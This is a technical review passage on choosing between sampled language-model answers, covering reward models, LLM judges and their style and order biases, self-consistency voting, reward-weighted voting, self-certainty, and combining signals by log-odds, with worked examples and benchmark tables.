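When a reward model's chosen and rejected answers are used to train a new reward model, the new model can learn the old one's mistakes. In *West-of-N*, Pace, Mallinson and colleagues (2024) try to reduce the number of wrong labels by drawing 64 answers and pairing only the highest- and lowest-scoring ones. Mixing these pairs equally with human-labelled ones raised accuracy on human preferences by up to 2.3%, compared with about 1% from doubling the human data.

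The guarantee for the labels assumes that the first reward model's predicted preference is nearly right for every pair. This assumption is least likely to hold for the answers with the most extreme scores, which are the ones this method selects. If the first model gives its highest scores to long wrong answers, drawing 64 candidates makes it more likely that such an answer gets the label "chosen". Before each new round, a developer can have people label a sample of these pairs without seeing the scores, and stop if the model's labels are wrong more often than before.

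## Does a second judge catch the reward model's mistakes?

A judge model can catch many of a weak reward model's mistakes, especially in maths and programming, where it can check the work step by step. It catches far fewer when both models are biased towards the same style. The judge also makes mistakes, and the best reward models are now more accurate than some of the judges that developers use to check them.

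### How a judge model compares two answers

A judge model gets written instructions along with the prompt and the two answers. Xu and colleagues, for example, used DeepSeek-R1, an open model from early 2025 that reasons at length before answering. Their instructions list six criteria: helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity, verbosity and safety. The judge has to end with 1 if the first answer is better, 2 if the second is, or 0 if it really can't tell the difference. Software reads the number and discards the reasoning.

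A judge is still useful because it can write out its reasoning. In the problem about Maria's tickets, it can reread the question, determine that the answer should be the amount of money left, and reject the solution that stopped at 12. A reward model has to produce its score in a single pass, without writing out any steps.

A verdict of 0 doesn't show whether both answers are good or both are bad. Best-of-two must still return one of them, and the simplest rule is to keep the one the reward model scored higher. The same rule can settle cases where the judge's verdict changes when the answers' order is reversed.

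More detailed instructions help only if they ask about the right things. Kawabata and Sugawara (2026), in *C2*, gave judges checklists of yes/no questions that a language model had written for each prompt. They tested them on 300 pairs from the hard split of RM-Bench, where the wrong answer has the more elaborate style. The judge was Qwen3-8B, a small open model, with extra training in comparing answers:

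| Checklist | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 61.0% |
| Picked at random | 62.4% |
| Rated good | 74.7% |
| Rated poor | 49.3% |

GPT-5 rated the checklists partly on how well they separated the right answer from the wrong one, so a developer who doesn't know the right answer can't simply pick the good checklists. Kawabata and Sugawara instead trained one model to write useful checklists and another to recognise misleading checklists and judge the answers without them. This raised accuracy on the full RM-Bench from 81.3% to 87.8%.

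### Models trained to judge

Any capable chat model can act as a judge if given suitable instructions. A generative reward model is a language model trained further to write judgments, often on the same preference pairs used to train an ordinary reward model.

*Inference-Time Scaling for Generalist Reward Modeling* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes DeepSeek-GRM, a judge built on Gemma 2 27B. It writes its own criteria for the prompt, then criticises both answers and gives each a score from 1 to 10. During training it received a reward of +1 when it gave the best answer the highest score and −1 otherwise. Because its judgments vary from one run to the next, software can run it 32 times, shuffling the answers each time, and add up the scores. Before the software adds them up, a second model can throw out the half of the judgments that look least reliable.

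The researchers built several other models on Gemma 2 27B for comparison. The middle column uses the right-or-wrong pairs from *Preference Proxy Evaluations*, in which both answers come from one generator:

| Model | RewardBench | Right-or-wrong pairs | Average of four benchmarks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain judge | 83.4 | 58.8 | 67.8 |
| Bradley-Terry reward model | 81.7 | 66.7 | 68.6 |
| DeepSeek-GRM, one judgment | 86.0 | 59.8 | 69.9 |
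| DeepSeek-GRM, 32 judgments | 88.5 | 60.4 | 71.0 |
| DeepSeek-GRM, 32 judgments, filtered | 90.4 | 63.2 | 72.8 |

DeepSeek-GRM has the best average, but the ordinary reward model does better on the pairs that most resemble best-of-two, where it picks the right answer 66.7% of the time. For a prompt that the generator solves half the time, choosing with the reward model would gain 8.4 points over a single answer. The filtered version of DeepSeek-GRM would gain 6.6 points and would have to write 32 judgments to do so.

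Comparison works better in competition maths when the judge is a strong reasoning model. In *GenSelect*, Toshniwal, Sorokin and colleagues (2025) had the open model QwQ-32B choose among 64 of its own solutions to each of 256 problems. They told it to group the solutions by final answer, look for contradictions and eliminate solutions with errors. A single solution was right 60.0% of the time. Selection raised this to 69.1% when QwQ graded each solution separately and to 72.1% when it compared solutions with one another. Selection with a 72-billion-parameter reward model for maths reached 66.8%, and a perfect chooser would have reached 85.2%.

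QwQ was as accurate comparing two solutions at a time as comparing 16. The only difference was the number of comparisons, since finding a winner among 64 solutions takes 63 two-way comparisons but only five 16-way ones. This is encouraging for best-of-two, because the judge evidently doesn't need to see many solutions at once to spot errors.

Small models can learn to compare solutions too. In *Learning Generative Selection for Best-of-N*, Toshniwal, Ficek and colleagues (2026) used reinforcement learning to train Qwen3-1.7B on sets that mixed correct and incorrect solutions. It then chose among eight of its own solutions to problems from the 2024 AIME, an American maths competition. Accuracy was 45% with one solution, 49% when the model chose before training, and 65% when it chose after training. An untrained model with 8 billion parameters chose about equally well, at 66%. Training helped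 much less in programming, where the best small model reached 37% and the 8-billion-parameter model 41%. The researchers suggest this was partly because the labels came from tests, and a buggy program can pass an incomplete set of tests.

A judge can also reach the right verdict for a bad reason, as in the French Revolution example. *RightDiff* tries to prevent this by making the judge work in four steps:

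1. List the differences between the two answers and mark each as material or immaterial. A factual error is material. Length is usually immaterial, unless the prompt asked for a certain length.
2. Turn the material differences into criteria.
3. Compare the answers on each criterion.
4. Weigh the results and give a verdict.

A larger model generates the training examples. It writes the criteria from a list of differences between the answers, without seeing the answers themselves, which makes it harder to tailor the criteria to an answer it already prefers. In the second stage of training, a wrong verdict gets no reward, and the reward for a correct verdict increases with how closely its reasons match a reference list.

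A judge based on Qwen3-8B reached 71.8% accuracy on RM-Bench when it was rewarded only for its verdicts, and its rate of correct verdicts without the correct evidence was 21.6%. Adding a reward for evidence raised accuracy to 76.1% and cut that rate to 5.1%. The paper calls its results state of the art, but its comparison leaves out stronger models such as Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B, an ordinary reward model of the same size that averages 82.6% on RM-Bench.

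### Sending only unfamiliar pairs to the judge

Running a judge on every pair is slow, so Xu and colleagues let a pair model decide most comparisons and sent only the unfamiliar ones to DeepSeek-R1. They trained the pair model, based on Llama 3.1 8B, on 6,766 human-labelled pairs from HelpSteer2-Preference. It measures unfamiliarity as follows:

1. The network reads the prompt and both answers and produces an internal vector.
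2. A fixed random transformation turns this vector into a list of 4,096 features, φ.
3. After training, one more pass over the training pairs records how well they cover each direction in the space of features. The result is a matrix Σ, which is small in well-covered directions.
4. For a new pair, unfamiliarity is

   u = √(1 + 10 × φᵀΣφ)

The value of u is close to 1 for a pair that resembles the training data and larger for an unfamiliar pair. The pair model divides its estimate of the score gap by u, so its predictions are less confident on unfamiliar pairs. If u is above a chosen threshold, the judge's verdict replaces the pair model's.

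As a control, Xu and colleagues sent the same number of pairs to the judge at random. The table gives accuracy on RM-Bench in percent:

| Pairs sent to the judge | Hard split, unfamiliar pairs sent | Hard split, random pairs sent | All splits, unfamiliar pairs sent | All splits, random pairs sent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 44.9 | 44.9 | 68.0 | 68.0 |
| 10.7% | 49.2 | 48.0 | 71.6 | 70.0 |
| 26.7% | 56.9 | 54.0 | 76.6 | 73.5 |
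| 44.1% | 65.3 | 59.1 | 81.9 | 77.1 |
| All | 78.9 | 78.9 | 88.1 | 88.1 |

If a generator solves a problem half the time and its pairs are as hard to rank as the benchmark's, using the pair model alone to choose between two answers would raise accuracy by 9 points over a single answer. Sending 44% of pairs to the judge would increase the gain to 16 points, and sending all of them would increase it to 19.

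The pair model was already good on RewardBench, so there was less to gain. Sending 42.5% of pairs to the judge raised accuracy from 87.3% to 91.6%, compared with 89.1% when the pairs were chosen at random and 92.3% for the judge alone. On the ordinary chat questions, the combination scored 98.3%, higher than either the pair model (95.8%) or the judge (95.5%) alone. This subset has only 358 pairs, but the result suggests that the two models make different mistakes there.

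RM-Bench took 518 seconds without the judge, 3,007 seconds when the 44% of pairs that were unfamiliar were sent to it, and 5,642 seconds when all pairs were sent. Sending the same number of random pairs took only 2,615 seconds, because the judge takes longer on unfamiliar ones. The method's advantage over random selection is therefore slightly smaller when measured by time instead of by calls to the judge. On RewardBench, sending unfamiliar pairs still gave higher accuracy in about the same time, with 90.6% in 540 seconds compared with 89.1% in 541 seconds for random pairs.

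Xu and colleagues also used the combined system to train a generator by reinforcement learning. For each of about 19,500 prompts, Llama 3.1 8B wrote four answers, and the system compared them in pairs. GPT-4.1 then judged the trained model's answers against those of an early GPT-4 on a set of difficult prompts called Arena-Hard:

| Reward during training | Win rate |
|---|---|
| No further training | 24.5% |
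| Pair model alone | 28.1% |
| 18% of pairs sent to the judge, unfamiliar ones | 29.8% |
| 18% of pairs sent to the judge, random ones | 28.5% |

Each figure has a margin of error of about two points, so the experiment can't show that the judge improved training. The differences on two other chat tests were also small.

The benchmark gains are much clearer, but a simpler rule might achieve them too. HelpSteer2 contains mostly everyday requests, and sending unfamiliar pairs to the judge helped most in maths and programming. If a developer instead sent the same number of pairs drawn at random from those two subjects, RM-Bench accuracy would be about 81.5%, based on the two models' accuracy in each subject. Xu and colleagues achieved 81.9%. A measure of unfamiliarity is still useful when software can't easily tell what a prompt is about, or when some topics within a subject are missing from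 the training data.

The benefit of a judge also depends on the reward model it checks. The 8-billion-parameter Llama version of Skywork-Reward-V2 alone scores 86.5% on the hard split, against DeepSeek-R1's 78.9%, and is also more accurate on the other two splits. A developer with a reward model like Xu and colleagues' could gain more by replacing it than by adding this judge, and wouldn't have to wait for a judge to write out its reasoning. A stronger judge could change that, so developers would need to repeat the comparison with the models available to them.

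### Why not send the closest pairs?

Xu and colleagues consult a second judge when a pair seems unfamiliar to the reward model, rather than when the two scores are close. A judge with broader knowledge is more likely to help if the reward model has seen nothing like the pair before. Close scores may only reflect disagreement among people, in which case there is no right answer for the judge to find.

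This argument is convincing for chat, where many close calls are matters of taste. It is weaker for maths, where one answer is usually right and a small gap often means that the reward model couldn't distinguish it from the wrong one. The paper compares its method only with random selection, so it doesn't show whether sending the judge the pairs with the smallest gaps would have done worse. A developer can test this on labelled mixed pairs by sending the judge the same number of pairs under each rule and counting the mistakes it corrects.

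### Mistakes on familiar pairs

Checking for unfamiliar prompts and small score gaps misses ordinary-looking pairs in which the reward model scores the wrong answer much higher. For example, a question about why the sky is blue is typical of preference data, so it wouldn't be flagged as unfamiliar. If the wrong answer is long and well organised, the reward model may score it far above the right one, and the judge would never see the pair.

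The hard split of RM-Bench seems to contain many such pairs. Suppose Xu and colleagues' system sent 44% of that split to the judge, the same share as for the whole benchmark. Accuracy rose by 20.4 points, so the judge must have been about 46 points more accurate than the pair model on the pairs it received. Sending the remaining 56% would have added another 13.6 points, so the judge was also about 24 points more accurate on the pairs the system classified as familiar.

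Style bias is the likely reason, since nearly all the confident mistakes that Singhal and colleagues found favoured the longer answer.

A developer could therefore also send the second judge pairs in which the higher-scoring answer is much longer or has much more formatting. This uses extra calls when the longer answer is better, but the judge can then confirm the choice. The developer could send a small random sample of the remaining pairs to estimate how many mistakes still get through.

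### The judge's own biases

Judges have many of the same weaknesses as reward models. *Toward robust LLM-based judges* (Zhou, Huang and colleagues, 2026) measured 12 of these weaknesses with a test set called JudgeBiasBench. For biases toward features such as length and flattery, a language model rewrote pairs of answers that people had already compared, adding the feature to the worse answer and removing it from the better one. Other tests changed only the order of the answers or the text around them.

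The main measure is the share of right verdicts that became wrong after the change. These are the results, in percent, for some of the 11 judges and 7 reward models:

| Model | Length | Formatting | Flattery | Order | All biases tested |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 11.2 | 22.1 | 8.1 | 9.6 | 10.2 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 22.5 | 17.6 | 9.2 | 7.9 | 11.8 |
| o4-mini | 30.5 | 13.7 | 14.8 | 9.1 | 12.3 |
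| Kimi-K2 | 13.0 | 12.2 | 11.9 | 25.4 | 12.4 |
| Qwen3-8B | 41.2 | 22.4 | 26.9 | 45.8 | 22.2 |
| Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B | 15.5 | 20.4 | 13.7 | – | 11.4 |
| Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B-v0.2 | 22.2 | 46.8 | 13.6 | – | 20.6 |

The reward models have no result for answer order because they score each answer separately. DeepSeek-R1 and o4-mini were more affected by length than the newer Skywork model was, so they would be poor choices for checking whether that model had picked an answer because of its length.

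These percentages exaggerate the harm, because changing a pair also turned some wrong verdicts into right ones. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, 384 of 4,504 verdicts went from right to wrong and 291 went from wrong to right, a net loss of 2 percentage points. The net loss was 5 points for DeepSeek-R1 and 10 for Qwen3-8B. For the newer Skywork model it was 1.5 points, which is too small to distinguish clearly from chance.

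The test may also miss biases that strong judges share. Zhou and colleagues kept a rewritten pair only if Gemini 2.5 Pro still preferred the better answer. This removed pairs in which the rewriting had accidentally changed the quality, but also any pair that Gemini misjudged.

Training on similar examples reduced the biases. In a reward model based on Llama 3.1 8B, the share of right verdicts that became wrong on the rewritten pairs fell from 31.2% to 9.3%. But the trained model was more accurate on those pairs (83.7%) than on the originals (77.2%), whereas a model that ignored these features should score about the same on both. It may have learned to mark answers down for extra length or formatting, which would help in this test because the worse answer always has them.

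All the judges in the table date from 2025 or earlier, and the evidence about newer ones conflicts. *When Can You Debias an LLM Judge?* found no preference for wordy answers in frontier judges. *Judging the Judges* (Soumik, 2026) found a large style bias in all five judges it tested, from Google, Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta. Position bias was far smaller. Both results can be right, since a judge could ignore length and still be swayed by other features of style.

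How a developer runs a judge can matter as much as which model it is. *BiasScope* (2026) describes JudgeBench as 620 pairs of answers, some written by GPT-4o and the rest by Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Each pair has one correct answer and one subtly wrong one, which makes JudgeBench a good test for best-of-two. Kawabata and Sugawara found that Qwen3-8B, without any training as a judge, chose correctly in both orders of the answers on 60.9% of pairs, compared with 25% for random guessing. Zhou and colleagues measured 45.4% for the same model. Differences in the instructions or in how much reasoning the model wrote probably explain the gap.

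A judge may also be biased towards its own writing, which JudgeBiasBench doesn't test. This should matter little in best-of-two, because both answers come from the same generator, but it matters more when one candidate is a revision by the judge model. A more serious problem with using one model as both generator and judge is that it may make the same factual errors in both roles. A model that usually names Sydney as the capital of Australia will probably choose "Sydney" over "Canberra" when judging. But QwQ's success at choosing among its own maths solutions shows that a model can still catch many of its own errors when it can check the steps.

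### When both models share a bias

Take the earlier reward model that was right on 96 of 150 mixed pairs. It was wrong on 54, and in 41 of those the correct answer was the shorter one. Suppose a developer now lets a judge decide all 150 pairs. In either case below, the judge overturns 14 of the 96 right choices:

| Judge | Mistakes corrected, correct answer longer (13) | Mistakes corrected, correct answer shorter (41) | Right choices overturned | Final accuracy |
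|---|---|---|---|---|
| No preference for length | 10 | 33 | 14 | 83% |
| Same preference for length | 10 | 12 | 14 | 69% |

The biased judge raises accuracy from 64% by 5 points, while the unbiased judge raises it by 19 points. If the biased judge overturned 22 correct choices instead of 14, it would not improve accuracy.

Agreement between a reward model and a judge is weak evidence that a choice is right. In tests by Bharadwaj and colleagues, both kinds of model often disagreed with people about vague answers, so they could both confidently pick the same vague answer. Adding more judges doesn't help if they all have the same preference. *UDA* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reduced the spread of ratings between judges by up to 63.4% by adjusting each judge's ratings towards the group's consensus. This also brought the ratings closer to human judgments on average, but it can't remove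 a bias that the whole group shares.

Telling the judge to ignore length may not work. According to Yang, Bao and colleagues (2025), in *Any Large Language Model Can Be a Reliable Judge*, prompt-based fixes fail against deep-rooted biases because models have a limited ability to examine their own judgments. They therefore use a separate model to detect the bias.

The judge also shouldn't see which answer the reward model chose. In one JudgeBiasBench test, adding a statement to the prompt that most people preferred the worse answer turned 15% of DeepSeek-R1's correct verdicts and 20% of Claude 3.7 Sonnet's into wrong ones. Telling the judge the reward model's choice could have a similar effect, and the judge would then be more likely to repeat the reward model's mistakes.

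A developer can choose a judge by running several candidates on the labelled pairs that the reward model got wrong, with a separate count for pairs where the correct answer is shorter. The developer also needs to test the candidates on pairs the reward model got right, to see how many correct choices they would overturn. A judge with lower overall accuracy can be the better second judge if it corrects more of this reward model's mistakes and is used only on pairs where those mistakes are common.

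## Does agreement among sampled answers point to the right one?

Agreement points to the right answer if the generator gives that answer most often, and to a wrong one if a particular mistake is more common. With only two samples, agreement can't settle the choice, because either the answers match and there is nothing to choose, or they differ and each has one vote. A third sample can break the tie, but on some prompts it makes the choice worse.

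### Voting on final answers

Self-consistency means sampling several solutions to a problem and returning the most common final answer. In *Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models*, Wang, Wei and colleagues (2022) expected this to work because correct solutions tend to reach the same answer, even by different methods, while incorrect ones tend to reach different answers. In the problem about Maria, who has 20 euros and buys three tickets at 4 euros each, one solution might subtract 12 from 20 and another might subtract 4 three times. Both give 8, while incorrect solutions could give 12, 16 or 9.

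Wang and colleagues sampled 40 solutions per problem from PaLM, a Google model with 540 billion parameters, and compared the most common final answer with the answer from a single solution at temperature zero. Voting raised accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, from 56.5% to 74.4% without a reward model or additional training. The right answer gets few votes when a model rarely reaches it, and accuracy for UL2, a much weaker model, rose only from 4.1% to 7.3%.

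With two samples and a coin flip to break ties, pair accuracy is one half, so the success rate is the same as for a single answer. The second sample can help only if something else, such as a reward model, breaks the tie.

### What a third sample adds

Suppose the reward model is right on 70% of mixed pairs. When two samples disagree, the software draws a third and keeps whichever answer it matches. If it matches neither, the reward model chooses between the original two. The result depends on the prompt, as these made-up figures show:

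| Mixed pair | Third sample matches the right answer | Third sample matches the wrong answer | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maria's tickets: 8 or 12 | 60% | 20% | 0.6 + 0.2 × 0.7 = 74% |
| Capital of Australia: Canberra or Sydney | 30% | 50% | 0.3 + 0.2 × 0.7 = 44% |

The third sample adds 4 points on the ticket problem and subtracts 26 on the capital question. It comes from the same generator as the other two, so the percentages only reflect how often the generator gives each answer. The generator produces "Sydney" half the time, so another sample often repeats it.

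If c is the chance of matching the right answer and w the chance of matching the wrong one, the third sample helps when

c / (c + w) > the reward model's pair accuracy

The left side is 75% for the ticket problem, just above the reward model's 70%, and 37.5% for the capital question. A better reward model therefore makes this kind of vote less useful. With a pair accuracy of 80%, the third sample would do harm even on the ticket problem.

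*Beyond Majority Voting* (2025) generalizes this comparison. Equal votes are the best way to pool repeated samples from one model, because every sample is equally reliable. When voters differ in accuracy and there are two possible answers, each vote's weight should be proportional to log(accuracy / (1 − accuracy)). The reward model's vote then gets a weight of 0.85. A matching third sample gets 1.10 on the ticket problem but −0.51 on the capital question, where a vote for an answer is evidence against it. However, the software has no information about which kind of prompt it has, so it can't choose between these two weights.

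The reward model could also score the third sample and pick the best of the three. If its scores for right and wrong answers follow equally wide bell curves, this gives 73% on the ticket pairs, which is almost as good as voting, and 64% on the capital pairs, which is far better than voting. The calculation assumes that the reward model's mistakes on different samples are independent, which is optimistic when two samples both say "Sydney".

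Drawing many more samples makes the vote more decisive without making it more correct. According to *Reasoning Planning for Language Models* (2025), the chance that the rarer of two answers wins a vote of N samples is at most

exp(−N × (√commoner − √rarer)²)

where the square roots are of the two answers' frequencies. With 40 samples, "12" would beat "8" at most 1.4% of the time. With 200 samples, "Canberra" would beat "Sydney" at most 0.6% of the time.

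Agreement between the first two samples is just as ambiguous. If the remaining 20% of the generator's answers to each prompt are identical, two matching answers are right 82% of the time on the ticket problem but 24% of the time on the capital question.

### Adding reward scores to the vote

Reward-weighted voting adds up the scores of the samples that reach each final answer and returns the answer with the highest total. With two conflicting samples, each total is a single score, so the method picks the same answer as best-of-two. Suppose instead that there are three solutions to the ticket problem. One gives 12 and scores 2.0, while the other two give 8 and score 1.2 and 1.1. The totals are 2.0 for 12 and 2.3 for 8, so the method returns 8, even though best-of-three would pick 12.

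A pairwise-trained reward model is poorly suited to this method because its scores include an unknown constant for each prompt. Subtracting 2 from all three scores changes the totals to 0 for "12" and −1.7 for "8", so the wrong answer wins. Adding 100 changes them to 102 and 202.3, which are nearly proportional to the number of votes. The constant determines how much each extra vote counts, and whether it counts for or against an answer.

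*Best-of-Majority* (2025) notes that reward-weighted voting has done better than plain voting in practice, but proves that it can fall short even with an exact reward function. For example, an answer with a reward of 1 that appears once loses to an answer with a reward of 0.5 that appears three times. In *Demystifying LLM-as-a-Judge*, Halder and Pehlevan (2026) describe one remedy, which is to use frequency only to discard implausible answers and then let the reward model choose among the rest. In a large pool, this can keep a rare answer with an inflated score from being chosen. But when there are only two samples and they conflict, both answers are equally frequent, so frequency can't rule either one out.

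Another way to combine the two signals is to repeat best-of-n many times and take a vote among the winners. Doing this with fresh samples would be expensive, so Rakhsha, Madan and colleagues (2025), in *Majority of the Bests*, reuse one pool:

1. Draw N answers and score each one once.
2. Pick m of them at random, with repeats allowed, where m is smaller than N. The square root of N works well.
3. Record the final answer of the top-scoring one.
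4. Repeat about 10,000 times and return the final answer that wins most often.

The repeats need no further calls to the generator or the reward model. They amount to a vote weighted by each sample's rank. With 16 answers and subsets of 4, the top-scoring answer wins 23% of the draws, the second 19% and the third 15%. If the second and third agree, their combined share exceeds the first's by 34% to 23%. Only the order of the scores matters, so the unknown constant has no effect.

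Rakhsha and colleagues designed the method for prompts where best-of-n is unreliable but picks the right answer more often than any single wrong one. On one maths question, a single sample was right 30% of the time, and best-of-n was right less than 80% of the time however many samples it chose from. On about 175 of 500 maths questions, best-of-64 had between a 10% and a 90% chance of picking the right answer. On such questions, a vote among the winners of repeated rounds is much more reliable than a single round if the right answer is the most likely winner, but it makes failure more likely if a wrong answer is.

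The team tested five sets of questions with three generators and two reward models, which makes 30 combinations, and their method improved on best-of-n in 25. The table gives accuracy in percent for one generator, Qwen2.5-3B, and one reward model, GRM, with 128 samples per question:

| Method | MATH500 | MMLU-Pro maths | MMLU-Pro chemistry | GSM8K | CommonsenseQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best-of-128 | 64.0 | 66.1 | 49.0 | 81.0 | 77.7 |
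| Self-consistency | 66.4 | 65.6 | 52.5 | 80.4 | 76.2 |
| Reward-weighted voting | 67.5 | 64.4 | 53.1 | 81.3 | 54.9 |
| Majority of the Bests | 70.0 | 69.3 | 56.5 | 82.9 | 77.4 |

Reward-weighted voting performed very poorly on CommonsenseQA, a multiple-choice test of everyday knowledge. Negative scores could explain this, because each extra vote with a negative score would lower an answer's total. On MATH500, across all six pairings of generator and reward model, Majority of the Bests beat best-of-n by 2.5 to 11.4 points but beat reward-weighted voting by at most 2.5 points. Because Majority of the Bests uses subsets smaller than the full pool of answers, it may also suffer less from the decline that Yano and colleagues predict for best-of-n when wrong answers' scores vary more than right answers' scores.

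None of this applies to very small pools. With three answers and subsets of two, the top-scoring answer wins five draws in nine, so it beats the other two even when they agree, which makes the method equivalent to best-of-three.

### Training a ranker on signs of agreement

The right answer is often somewhere in the pool but short of a majority. Marina, Moskovskiy and colleagues (2026), in *Boosting Self-Consistency with Ranking*, train a small model to find it. Their method, RISC, doesn't use a reward model. It ranks the candidate answers by five features:

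- how many votes the answer has relative to the most popular one
- how close its meaning is to the average of all the answers
- how much the solutions that reach it share intermediate steps
- whether any step in those solutions strays from the rest of the reasoning
- how long the final answer is in characters

The ranker learns from questions with known answers for which some samples were right and others wrong. With Llama 3.1 8B as the generator, RISC with 18 samples was more accurate on PopQA, a set of factual questions, than self-consistency, a plain vote, with 99. When both used 99 samples, RISC's accuracy was 6.8% higher on PopQA, 8.0% higher on HotpotQA, where questions combine several facts, and 3.6% higher on MATH500. These are relative gains, so the differences in percentage points are smaller.

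The advantage on factual questions probably comes partly from how answers are worded. A plain vote counts "Ferguson" and "Sir Alex Ferguson" as different answers, though they are close in meaning. *Efficient Best-Of-N with Radial Consensus Score* (2026) uses this closeness by choosing the answer nearest to the weighted centre of all the answers' meanings. In maths, two answers that look alike can differ in a crucial digit, and Marina and colleagues found that rankers trained on factual questions did much worse on MATH500.

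When two samples give different answers, most of RISC's features can't distinguish between them. Each answer has one vote, both are equally far from the midpoint between them, and there is no other solution with the same answer to compare steps with. Only the length of the final answer and the coherence of the steps can differ. A developer could add a reward score as a sixth feature, which would give the ranker another way to separate the two.

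### When there is no short final answer

Software can't count votes among essays, because even good ones don't match word for word. *Universal Self-Consistency with Large Language Models* (2023) instead asks a language model to read all the responses and pick the most consistent one. Small models do this poorly. In *Scalable Best-of-N Selection for Large Language Models via Self-Certainty*, Kang, Zhao and Song (2025) found that with Llama 3.1 8B, the method's accuracy on GSM8K fell from 87.3% with 8 responses to 85.7% with 64. On programming problems it did worse than a single response at temperature zero, although a larger model did better. With only two responses there is no majority, so the model is acting as a judge.

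A numerical alternative adds a similarity term to the reward score. Jinnai, Morimura and colleagues (2024), in *Regularized Best-of-N Sampling with Minimum Bayes Risk Objective for Language Model Alignment*, choose the answer with the highest

score + β × average similarity to all the samples

where β sets how much similarity counts. A separate small model turns each answer into a vector, and the similarity of two answers is the cosine of the angle between their vectors. Suppose two explanations of the blue sky have a similarity of 0.9 to each other, and a strange third one has 0.3 to both. Counting each answer's similarity of 1 to itself, the averages are 0.73, 0.73 and 0.53. If the strange answer scores 2.0 and the better of the others 1.2, best-of-three picks the strange one. With β = 5 the totals are 4.7 and 4.9, and the ordinary explanation wins.

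With only two answers, the term doesn't affect which one is chosen. Each answer's average similarity is (1 + similarity of A and B) / 2, so both get the same bonus.

Jinnai and colleagues tested the method on general requests and on Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness prompts, sampling up to 128 answers per prompt from a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model. They deliberately chose weak reward models, whose rankings correlated at only 0.32 to 0.40 with those of the stronger model that judged the results. Best-of-n with the similarity term beat both plain best-of-n and similarity alone in most settings. The best β ranged from 0.05 to 20 depending on the reward model and prompts, but about ten examples were enough to find a good value.

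It is less clear that agreement causes the improvement. In a follow-up paper, *Evaluation of Best-of-N Sampling Strategies for Language Model Alignment*, Ichihara, Jinnai and colleagues (2025) show that terms of this kind correspond to choosing the answer that holds up best under the worst plausible errors in the reward. But a much simpler term based on the answer's length did as well or better. Similarity of meaning is also poorly suited to catching a single wrong fact. The two sentences about Schrödinger's cat that differ only in "superposition" and "entanglement" would have nearly the same vector.

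### The generator's own certainty

The generator's own token probabilities hold a signal that works on two answers without votes or a reward model. Kang and colleagues call their version self-certainty. For each token in an answer, it measures how far the generator's probabilities were from treating all V tokens in the vocabulary as equally likely:

certainty at one token = −(1/V) × sum over the vocabulary of log(V × probability)

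An answer's self-certainty is the average of its tokens' scores. With a vocabulary of four, a token scores 0 if the probabilities are equal, 0.43 if they are 0.7, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.1, and 2.08 if they are 0.97, 0.01, 0.01 and 0.01. Software keeps the answer with the higher average. This takes almost no extra computation, but it requires access to the full probabilities. Self-certainty had almost no bias toward longer answers, unlike the other confidence measures that Kang and colleagues tried.

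One experiment compared self-certainty with voting on maths and code-reasoning problems, using Llama 3.1 8B and pools of 8 to 64 answers. Average accuracy was 47.9% for the first usable answer, 52.7% for the answer with the highest self-certainty and 56.2% for voting (self-consistency). Giving more votes to answers ranked higher by self-certainty reached 56.5% at its best setting. Self-certainty is therefore much better than taking the first usable answer, but it adds little when voting is possible. It is most useful where voting isn't useful, and on programming problems it beat a single answer sampled at temperature zero with both generators tested.

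In *Certainty Is Not Just Correctness*, Zhou, Zhu and colleagues (2026) tested four measures of certainty on five newer models, using competition maths and graduate-level science questions. All four measures were better at predicting which questions a model tends to get right than at distinguishing right from wrong answers to the same question. Best-of-two depends on the second ability. There, certainty did barely better than a coin flip for GPT-OSS-20B, an open model from OpenAI, but comparatively well for the small Gemma 4 E4B. A developer therefore has to test certainty on each generator before relying on it.

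Certainty also depends on the kind of text in the answer. In all five models, digits, mathematical symbols, punctuation and formatting had higher average certainty than ordinary words. An answer full of lists and numbers could therefore look more certain without being more accurate, which is another form of style bias. In four of the five models, certainty measured only on the tokens of the final answer separated right answers from wrong ones better than certainty measured over the whole response.

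### Paying for more samples

Most of the gain from voting comes from the first few samples. In Kang and colleagues' test on GSM8K, accuracy was 82.1% for the first usable answer, 89.4% for a vote among 8 and 91.0% for a vote among 64. But generating even 8 answers takes four times as much compute as generating the two needed for best-of-two. Zhou and colleagues reduced the number of tokens by using certainty early in the responses to decide how many to draw. They then weighted the votes by certainty near the end. This method reached 79.5% accuracy, compared with 78.7% for a vote among 256 responses, and used 82% fewer tokens. The saving came from deciding early how many responses to draw, while the benefit of weighting the votes depended on the model.

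With two candidates, drawing a third only when they disagree uses the fewest samples. On the ticket problem that would happen 56% of the time, for an average of 2.56 samples, though users would wait longer whenever a third was needed.

Developers can use the labelled mixed pairs they already have to check whether a third sample is worth drawing. Suppose the reward model is right on 96 of 150 pairs, and a third sample for each pair matches the right answer 70 times, the wrong one 50 times and neither 30 times. When the third sample matches one of the answers, it matches the right one 58% of the time, which is less than the reward model's 64%. Letting the third sample decide those pairs, and the reward model the other 30, would lower the number of right choices from 96 to about 89.

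## How should the signals be combined, and when should neither answer be chosen?

If a reward model and a judge model each output only a preferred answer, using both gives no better choices than using the more accurate one alone. Combining them helps when they also output their confidence, when the cheaper model can decide some pairs by itself, or when the system may return neither answer. Their agreement is weaker evidence that a choice is right if they tend to make the same mistakes, as current judge models often do.

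### Adding log-odds

Suppose the reward model is right on 70% of mixed pairs and the judge on 80%, and their mistakes are independent. Each verdict again counts by its log-odds, log(a/(1 − a)) for an accuracy of a, which gives 0.847 for the reward model and 1.386 for the judge. Log-odds from independent signals add up when the signals favour the same answer and subtract when they don't:

- They agree: 1.386 + 0.847 = 2.233, so their shared choice is right with probability σ(2.233), or 90%.
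- They disagree: 1.386 − 0.847 = 0.539, so the judge's choice is right with probability σ(0.539), or 63%.

The judge's choice is more likely to be right in both cases, and always following it gives the judge's own accuracy of 80%. Adding a second reward model with the same accuracy as the first and independent mistakes would change this, because the two reward models' votes, at 0.847 each, would together outweigh the judge's 1.386. A majority vote of the three would be right 82.6% of the time.

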